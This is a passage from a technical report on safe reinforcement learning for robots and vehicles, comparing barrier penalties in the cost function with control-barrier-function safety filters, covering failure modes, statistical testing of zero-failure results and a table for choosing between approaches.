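If a distance sensor reads 0.1 m too much, a policy that holds a measured margin of 0.15 m has a true margin of 0.05 m. With the noise in the earlier example, its crossing probability rises from 0.135% to 16% per step. A delay has a similar effect, since at 2 m/s a reading 0.05 seconds old is 0.1 m out of date. In both cases the logged barrier cost looks normal, because the program computed it from the wrong margin. Only an independent measurement, such as the simulator's true position or an external camera, reveals the error. Obstacles that the sensors can't see add no barrier cost until they come into view.

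The remedy is to subtract the worst expected error from the margin. When both faults are present, this removes 0.2 m of usable space around every obstacle. Raising the weight is a poor substitute because it adds a different margin at each obstacle.

The formula for the margin can also be wrong, for instance if it leaves out the stopping distance. The designer can check it by starting the simulated system at small positive margins and applying the strongest evasive action. If the system still fails, either the formula is wrong or a better evasive action exists.

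Even correct margins can require incompatible actions. Squires and colleagues prove that the smallest of several margins works as a control barrier function if, in every state, a single action satisfies the condition for all of them. Their aircraft has limits on speed, pitch and altitude. At its minimum speed, with the nose above the pitch limit, even full thrust may not stop it from slowing further, so a designer cannot check the speed limit in isolation. Kushwaha and Biron describe a similar conflict between balancing a pole on a cart and keeping the cart on its track.

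When barriers in a cost function conflict, the policy compromises between them and the program reports no error. In a passage 0.2 m wide, two equal inverse barriers keep the robot in the middle, 0.1 m from each wall. If one wall's barrier has four times the weight of the other's, the robot moves to 0.133 m from the wall with the larger weight and 0.067 m from the other. With the same noise as before, its chance of touching either wall rises from 4.6% to 9.5% per step. Multiplying both weights by ten changes neither probability. The designer can forbid the passage and accept a longer route, or decide in advance which limit the robot may break.

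### Policies that stall or refuse the task

In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), He, Shi and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm, to train a simulated vehicle with and without a penalty for violating the constraints. They tested both policies from 141 starting states.

| Training | Runs without violation | Average task cost |
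|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 70.9% | 120 |
| With penalty | 82.3% | 561 |

The task cost is the squared distance from the target, summed over 1,000 steps, so a vehicle that stays one unit away for the whole run has a cost of 1,000. Some trajectories of the penalised policy never reached the target. A hand-designed controller that combines attraction to the target with repulsion from obstacles also got stuck, in one case inside an obstacle. From that same starting state, model predictive control with hard constraints obeyed every limit but also never reached the target.

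A learner can also avoid safety costs by ending the run early. In Squires and colleagues' driving task, each unsafe state adds 1 to the safety cost, and the run ends if the car leaves the road. Several algorithms that tried to limit this cost learned to crash early, because a crash added only 1 while driving on could add hundreds. The algorithm that ignored safety costs had fewer unsafe runs than any of them, because crashing would have stopped it from collecting reward. A designer who compared only average costs would therefore have chosen the wrong policy.

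A policy that fails to complete its task is sometimes behaving correctly. In the aircraft task, the pitch limit allows a climb of about 17 m between waypoints, but some waypoints are up to 25 m higher or lower than the one before, so a safe policy has to miss some of them.

To find out why a system stalls at an obstacle, the designer can steer it round by hand and compare the total training cost of the detour, including the barrier, with that of standing still. If the detour has the lower cost, the learner has failed to find it, and more exploration or a separate route planner may help. If the detour has the higher cost, the objective favours standing still, and further training won't change that. The designer then has to lower the barrier weight, which narrows the margin, or raise the reward for arriving. An episode that ends early needs a final penalty at least as large as the cost it would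 otherwise have accumulated, although a very large penalty can distort the critic.

### Conditions unlike those in training

A policy trained on a dry floor has no data about wet floors, where stopping distances are longer, so its barrier may take effect too late. Testers can check for this by changing one condition at a time, such as friction, load, sensor delay or obstacle speed, and increasing the change until the policy fails. The size of the change at failure is more informative than a pass at one chosen setting.

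Varying the conditions during training usually helps, but training takes longer, and the policy is often slower or more cautious than necessary under ordinary conditions.

### The test procedure

1. Choose several barrier weights, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At each weight, train at least five policies with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Count the violations during training.
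2. Stop the learning and run every policy from the same few hundred starting states. Sort the runs into those that reached the target safely, those that stayed safe but did not arrive, and those with a violation. Record the smallest true margin and the task cost of each run.
3. Trace the failures with the log, repair their causes and retrain.
4. Choose a weight at which all the seeds do well and the neighbouring weights give similar results.
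5. Test the chosen policy under changed conditions and from unsafe starts.
6. Run it on new starting states, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and use only these runs for the final failure rate.

Tests should count violations during training separately, because a learner can leave the safe set long before it converges. Belouadah and colleagues report the share of training epochs, after the first 30% of training, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. They also measure how long the policy takes to return below the limit and how much reward it keeps while doing so. A designer concerned with single violations should count unsafe runs instead, as Squires and colleagues do. On the aircraft task, each of their five comparison algorithms had at least 10,000 unsafe runs during training, including two whose cost was close to zero by the end.

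The smallest margin in each run reveals near misses that a count of violations leaves out. Two policies may both finish 1,000 runs without a violation, even though one never comes closer than 8 cm to an obstacle and the other comes within 1 cm in 50 runs. The second is probably much closer to failing. Averaging the smallest margins over all runs can hide this difference, so the designer should also report the margin in the worst run and the average over the worst 10% of runs.

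Tests should cover several penalty weights because the policy can change abruptly between them. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), a planner with a penalty of 1 for failure went straight through an obstacle, at 100% risk, while heavy penalties often made it overly conservative. If the policy jumps from too risky to too conservative, a finer search over weights may find no policy in between, as in a small example in *Vulcan* (2018).

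### How little zero failures prove

If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A machine that makes 1,000 runs a day could fail about three times a day and still have had a 5% chance of passing that test. He and colleagues report a safety rate of 100% for several controllers with their learned safety filter, but 141 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.1%. They also started the runs only from states that two learned safety functions had classified as safe.

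The runs have to be independent. A thousand steps of a single run don't count as a thousand tests, and neither do a thousand runs from nearly the same starting state.

Runs of one policy are also weak evidence about the next policy the same method produces. If training with five seeds gives five good policies, up to 45% of all seeds could still give bad ones, by the same formula. This matters if the designer plans to retrain for every new machine.

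Choosing the best of many policies by their test results can also make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy that fails in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Among 20 such policies, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 94%. The designer would naturally pick that one, so the final test needs new runs.

It takes about three million runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs. That many runs is impractical on most real machines and requires a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. Deliberately searching for difficult situations finds failures much faster, but the share of runs that fail in such a search is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Kushwaha and Biron list the validation of rare events among the field's open problems.

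## Deciding whether to add a hard constraint

A barrier in the cost protects a system only as well as the policy minimises that cost. A safety filter removes this dependence by correcting each action before the machine carries it out. At every time step, the learner looks at the state $x$ and proposes an action $u_{\text{prop}}$. The filter then finds the nearest action that satisfies the control barrier function inequality:

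$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The objective is quadratic in $u$ and the constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic program, which a standard solver handles in milliseconds. Actuator limits go in as extra constraints.

Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity is 0.5 m from a wall, so $h = 0.5$, and the designer has chosen $\alpha(h) = h$. The inequality limits the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s, so a proposal of 0.3 m/s towards the wall is left unchanged. If the learner instead proposes 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it, the nearest permitted velocity is 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it, since changing the sideways speed would only increase the distance from the proposal. A tenth of a second later the robot is 0.45 m away, and the limit is 0.45 m/s. If the learner keeps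 proposing 1 m/s, the margin shrinks by 10% per step, to about 5 cm after 22 steps, but never reaches zero.

The filter's calculation doesn't use a value function, so a badly trained critic can make the robot inefficient but can't make it hit the wall. The filter does need a correct margin, a model of how the action changes that margin, and an actuator strong enough to satisfy the inequality.

### Filters in deep reinforcement learning

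An early combination with deep reinforcement learning came from Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*. Their filter works in discrete time and requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.1-second steps, this gives the same speed limits as the wall example. The designer supplies a rough model, and a Gaussian process learns from data what the model leaves out. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The filter assumes that the prediction is wrong by two standard deviations in the dangerous direction.

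Cheng and colleagues state that the system then stays safe with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof requires the error bars to hold at every state the system visits, but two standard deviations give 95% confidence only at a single state. Over a long run, the true probability of staying safe could be well below 95%, so a designer who wants 95% for a whole run needs wider error bars.

Filtering can also keep the policy from learning from its mistakes, as it did in the CBF-RL tests. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposed action. The policy then improves around the actions the machine actually took, and the filter needs to correct less over time.

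They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. Two standard algorithms without a filter severely violated the limit while learning. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe set, and by the end of training the filter was inactive. In a second test, the learner drove the fourth car in a line of five. The reward penalised gaps of 3 m or less to encourage the learner to keep its distance, and the filter enforced a hard limit of 2 m for when it didn't. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training.

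*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that with an idealised, minimally restrictive filter, learning eventually performs as well as the best policy under the hard constraint, because such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, including the best one. Its experiments on Safety Gymnasium had no violations with a valid filter. The filter in the wall example, however, is not minimally restrictive. A robot that can stop instantly could safely drive at 1 m/s half a metre from the wall, but the filter slows it to 0.5 m/s.

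Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that correcting actions after the learner has chosen them loses the learning algorithm's convergence guarantees. If the filter that corrects the actions never changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, and the usual theory still applies to the actions the learner proposes, but not if the updates treat a corrected action as though the policy had chosen it. Suttle and colleagues avoid the issue with a single-stage method that samples actions under the hard constraint, which they tested on a simulated quadcopter among obstacles.

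Scaling up to machines without a good model is harder. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends Cheng's approach to simulated walking and running robots with speed limits. It replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks, trained on a million recorded transitions before the learner starts. The method had fewer violations than three algorithms that limit expected cost, but it still had some.

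One possible cause is the filter's safety margin, which uses the average noise level the networks predict and leaves out how much their predictions differ. Suppose half the networks predict that the robot will end up 0.1 m/s below the limit and half predict 0.1 m/s above, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. The filter then uses a mean prediction exactly at the limit and a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, although the real uncertainty is about ten times larger. The networks' predictions tend to differ where training data is scarce, which is where a filter most needs a wide margin.

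### The same learner with and without a barrier

The most direct test of a barrier in the cost against a separate safety layer is in the 2023 paper by Cohen and Belta, who had themselves proposed the first approach three years earlier. Their safety layer doesn't solve a quadratic program. It adds a push away from the boundary to whatever the learner proposes:

$$u = \hat u(x) - \frac{c_b}{2}R^{-1}g(x)^\top\nabla B(x), \qquad B(x) = \left(\frac{1}{h(x)} - \frac{1}{h(0)}\right)^2$$

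Here $\hat u$ is the learned action, $R$ is the weight on control effort, and $c_b$ sets the strength of the push. The barrier and its slope are zero at the target, so the push doesn't disturb the system there.

The algorithm keeps the learner's weights within fixed limits, so near the boundary the barrier's push exceeds any input the learner can command. The safety proof needs the weights to stay within those limits but does not need them to be right. It also requires the input to be unlimited and to affect the margin directly near the boundary, so a barrier on distance alone would not work for a car that brakes.

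In the wall example, suppose the target is 1 m from the wall, $R = 1$, and the learner keeps proposing 1 m/s towards the wall. The robot stops 0.39 m from the wall with $c_b = 0.1$ and about 0.10 m from it with $c_b = 0.001$. A large $c_b$ leads to impractically high speeds near the wall. At 0.1 m, for example, $c_b = 0.1$ gives 90 m/s away from the wall. With a small $c_b$, the same problem occurs closer to the wall. Cohen and Belta warn that a very small $c_b$ can require inputs beyond what the actuators can deliver.

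The controller fits its description as minimally invasive only when $c_b$ is small. With $c_b = 0.1$ and the robot 0.5 m from an obstacle, the barrier term adds a velocity of 0.4 m/s away from the obstacle. If the learned policy outputs a harmless 0.3 m/s toward the obstacle, the robot backs away. A quadratic program would leave that velocity unchanged.

The main experiment used the system

$$\dot x_1 = -0.6x_1 - x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1^3 + x_2u$$

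which had to reach the origin while satisfying $x_1 \le 1 - x_2^2$. The learner did not know the coefficients of the uncontrolled motion and estimated them as it went. Cohen and Belta ran it in three versions:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| No barrier | Reached the origin but broke the limit several times |
| Barrier in the cost, $20B(x)$ | Left the safe set early on, then converged to a safe policy |
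| No barrier in the cost, separate push with $c_b = 1$ | Reached the origin and stayed inside throughout |

The second version failed because the system reached the boundary before the learner had time to find anything close to the exact minimiser, which would never have crossed it. The barrier itself was not weak. The added cost is 20 at a margin of 0.5 and 1,620 at a margin of 0.1, and it grows with the inverse square of the margin, so touching the boundary has an infinite total cost.

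The comparison may slightly understate the cost barrier's performance. The 2020 method also included a barrier term in the fitted value function, which pushed the system away from the boundary before any learning. The 2023 paper describes the critic as three simple polynomial functions and doesn't mention a barrier term. If the second version lacked this term, the original method might have done better. The paper also shows only one path per version. Still, the result is expected from the theory, since the cost-based proof doesn't cover the period before convergence.

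The example also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The input has no effect at the boundary point $(1, 0)$, because it is multiplied by $x_2$, which is zero there. The system is still safe at that point because the margin rises at a rate of 0.6 without control. A remark in the paper covers this kind of exception.

In a second test, a velocity-controlled robot had to reach the origin past a round obstacle. Cohen and Belta combined the push with the learner and, separately, with the exact optimal controller for the problem without the obstacle. Both robots got stuck behind the obstacle at first. The robot with the exact controller stayed there, while the learner's weights kept changing until its robot moved round the obstacle and reached the target. The advantage came from continued learning more than from the learned policy. Once a designer freezes the weights, the controller is again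 a fixed continuous function of the state, which cannot reach the target from every starting point.

### Learning the filter from data

If there is no model, the designer can try to learn the filter itself. A state-action control barrier function gives a number to each pair of state and action, and the filter permits an action if the number is at least zero. In this report's sign convention, the best such function satisfies

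$$Q(x,u) = \min\left\{h(x),\ \max_{u'} Q(x^+,u')\right\}$$

where $x^+$ is the next state. The number is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes action $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Take the car from the braking example, 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with half-second steps and the distance as its margin. If it brakes fully, it eventually stops 2 m short, so $Q = 2$. If it coasts for one step, it has 7 m left and needs 10, so $Q = -3$. Once a program has learned $Q$ from recorded transitions, the filter can reject coasting without predicting anything.

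*State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for learning $Q$. In discrete time, the ordinary filter problem for a nonlinear system is usually nonconvex, so a solver may be slow or return a poor answer. The paper uses a formula for $Q$ that is quadratic in the action, which makes the filter problem convex.

In the vehicle study described earlier, penalizing violations made a policy trained by deep deterministic policy gradient unsafe in fewer runs but much worse at its task. He and colleagues also tested both policies with two filters, one using a learned barrier and a neural network model of the vehicle, and the other using only the learned $Q$. The table gives the number of unsafe runs out of 141 and the average task cost.

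| Training | No filter | Filter with learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 41 unsafe, cost 120 | 29 unsafe, cost 141 | 5 unsafe, cost 188 |
| With penalty | 25 unsafe, cost 561 | 15 unsafe, cost 571 | 0 unsafe, cost 612 |

The unpenalised policy with the state-action filter was safer than the penalised policy without a filter and had about a third of the cost. Adding the filter to the penalised policy reduced unsafe runs from five to none in 141, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, and the vehicle still performed the task poorly. The best learned controller in the study learned its value function using only the actions that the filter permits, and had no unsafe runs at a cost of 174.

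All the runs, including the five that failed, began in states that the filter had classified as safe, so a correct filter would have prevented those failures. He and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for this version, because repeating the update for $Q$ does not reliably shrink errors when there is no discounting. They do prove a guarantee for a version that learns from an existing safe controller. If the errors in the conditions on $Q$ are at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough to tighten the margin by $2\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With their values of $\varepsilon = 0.083$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this comes to 0.18. But the filter then inherits the safe controller's weaknesses, and in one test it could not help from a starting point where that controller got stuck inside an obstacle.

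The training data included a million random combinations of states and actions, some of them outside the limits. Exceeding the limits is fine in a simulator but unacceptable on most real machines, as the paper acknowledges.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary discounted value function with a failure penalty that grows over time. The penalty at step $t$ is $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100 at the start of a run, 273 after 100 steps and about 2,040 after 300. The growth cancels the discounting, so the penalty discounted to the start of the run is always 100, which is more than the agent can collect in reward before failing. States from which failure is unavoidable therefore have negative values, however late the failure comes. The filter accepts a proposed action if its value is above zero and otherwise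 substitutes the action with the highest safety value, which can be an abrupt change.

This guarantee also requires exact values. When the values are learned, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold above zero until the filter works in practice, and they tested the method on a soft robotic limb. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter with PPO, penalizing both constraint violations and departures from the proposed action. These penalties are soft constraints, so training alone cannot make the filter a hard constraint, and its usefulness depends on the verification that follows.

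### How filters fail

The most basic objection is that the designer may have no valid barrier. Cheng and colleagues call the availability of one a significant assumption of their work, and He and colleagues note that no method produces one for every nonlinear system. A bad filter can also do harm. In the vehicle study, He and colleagues added the filter with the learned model to a hand-designed controller that already avoided obstacles. Unsafe runs went from 26 to 27, and the task cost rose by 40%. They suspect that errors in the model and in the barrier compounded each other.

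A hard constraint can leave the filter with no solution. Suppose a current carries a boat towards a quay at 0.8 m/s and its engine can push it back at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the boat always approaches at 0.3 m/s or more. If $h$ is the distance to the quay in metres and $\alpha(h) = h$, the filter has no solution once the boat is within 0.3 m. Many programs add a slack variable, which lets the action violate the inequality by some amount $\epsilon$ for a large penalty, so that the solver always returns an answer. Here the answer is full reverse, and the boat still hits the quay.

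Cheng and colleagues describe slack as graceful degradation and show that the margin stays above $-\epsilon/\eta$, provided the required slack never exceeds $\epsilon$ wherever the margin is above that bound. With a slack of 2 cm per step and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound allows a violation of up to 20 cm. The boat's required slack keeps growing, so the bound does not apply.

The continuous-time guarantee holds only if the program computes and applies the input continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. With $\alpha(h) = 3h$, for example, the filter allows 1.5 m/s at half a metre from a wall. If the program computes a new action only every half second, the robot would travel 0.75 m before the next one, which is farther than the wall. Rewriting the condition for discrete steps, as in Cheng's filter, guarantees safety only at the sampling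 instants, according to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* adds a fixed buffer to the limit that the next sampled margin must meet, which covers any drop in the margin between samples.

Delay also limits $\alpha$. If the filter acts on measurements that are $\tau$ seconds old and the learner keeps driving toward the wall, the margin follows $\dot h(t) = -\alpha h(t-\tau)$. The margin overshoots zero when $\alpha\tau$ is greater than $1/e$, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, $\alpha$ should be no more than about 3.7.

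As with the car approaching a wall, a filter with a steep $\alpha$ corrects the robot's motion late and abruptly. A gentler $\alpha$ starts the correction earlier but slows the robot near every wall, including walls it would not have hit.

**A safety filter can create unwanted resting points.** Suppose the target is the origin, a long flat wall runs along $x_1 = 2$, and a robot starts at $(3, 1)$ with a proposed velocity that always points straight at the target. The filter removes the part of the velocity that would break the inequality and keeps the part along the wall. The robot slides towards $(2, 0)$, the point of the wall nearest to the target, and stays there. The same happens from every nearby starting point. Behind a round obstacle, a robot gets stuck only if it is exactly on the line through the target and the obstacle's centre.

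*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) proves that a plain filter can create undesired equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set. Some designs that add a condition for reaching the target can also create them in the interior. Filters can also trap the system in endless loops or let its state grow without bound. These failures don't violate the safety requirement, so a test that counts only collisions will miss them.

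### A learned bound on the probability of failure

Under random disturbances, the designer may only be able to limit the probability of failure. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, learn a function $B$ for this purpose. Despite the name, their soft barrier is not a cost charged at each state, and it doesn't go to infinity. It must meet four conditions:

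- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- $B$ is at most $\eta$ at every starting state. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the one in Cheng's filter.)
- The expected value of $B$ after the next step is never higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\eta$. Suppose a robot moves 10 cm left or right at random every second. It stops for good if it reaches a dock at 0, and it falls if it reaches a ledge at 1 m. Let $B$ be its distance from the dock in metres. $B$ is 1 at the ledge, and its average after each move equals its current value. A robot that starts at 0.1 m therefore falls with probability at most 10%. A higher probability would make the average value of $B$ larger than 0.1, violating the last condition.

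Wang and colleagues train a model of the environment, the function $B$ and the policy together. The training objective rewards the policy's return and subtracts a weight times $\eta^2$. Training can therefore loosen the bound on failure to gain reward, and the method doesn't keep $\eta$ below a limit set in advance.

The method was compared with two algorithms that limit expected cost, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task and 500 test runs for each.

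| Task | Learned barrier, safe runs | Its lower bound | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Pole on a cart | 100% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| Rocket landing | 100% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Drone | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 91% |

The method was at least as safe as the others on every task, but another method earned more reward on three of the four. The bounds are loose. For the pole on a cart, the bound allows failure in up to 13% of runs, but no runs failed in the tests.

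They are also weaker than proofs. The argument requires the four conditions to hold at every state, but the program checks averages over samples, so a rise in $B$ at one state can cancel a fall at another. Wang and colleagues observed $B$ rising at some points. To allow for model error, they enlarge the unsafe region by the largest difference they found between the model and the environment, then train $B$ again. The result is a cautious estimate for the final policy, and they note that the bound may be invalid during learning. The method also does not cover systems with sudden contacts, such as a foot striking the ground, and training took between eight hours and a day.

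### Making the choice

When failures only cost money, the designer can compare the expected loss from failures with the cost of preventing them. If tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3% per run and a collision costs €2,000, the expected loss is up to €6 per run. A filter that adds a minute to each run, at a cost of 50 cents, is then worth having. If a collision costs €20, the expected loss is at most 6 cents per run, and a barrier in the cost function is enough. The designer should not use this comparison to decide when a failure could injure someone.

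A designer who adds a filter should usually keep the barrier in the cost, with a smaller weight, so that the policy learns to slow down early and the filter rarely has to act. If the filter's log still shows frequent corrections at the end of training, the policy is relying on the filter, and removing it would be dangerous. Yang and colleagues found this in policies trained with a filter but no barrier reward.

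In the table below, "ample" actuators can satisfy the inequality everywhere in the safe set with some force to spare.

| Cost of a failure | Model of the machine | Actuator limits | Training on the real machine? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as a reset | Any | Any | No | Barrier in the cost alone |
| Small, but repeated failures add up | Rough | Ample | Yes | Barrier in the cost, plus a simple filter during training |
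| Serious | Good | Ample | Yes or no | Filter that stays on after training, plus a light barrier in the cost |
| Serious | Good | Tight | Yes or no | Find a smaller safe set that the actuators can defend, for example with a backup controller, then add the filter and light barrier |
| Serious | Rough, with a known limit on its error | Ample | Yes | Filter that assumes the worst error from the first step, relaxed as data improve the model |
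| Serious | Good on average, but disturbances have no firm limit | Any | No | Set an acceptable failure probability, use a learned bound as a guide, and test the final policy separately |
| Serious | None, but a realistic simulator exists | Any | No | Barrier in the cost plus a filter learned in simulation, with no claim of a guarantee |
| Serious | None | Any | Yes | Do not start training until there is a model, a tested backup controller or a physical barrier |
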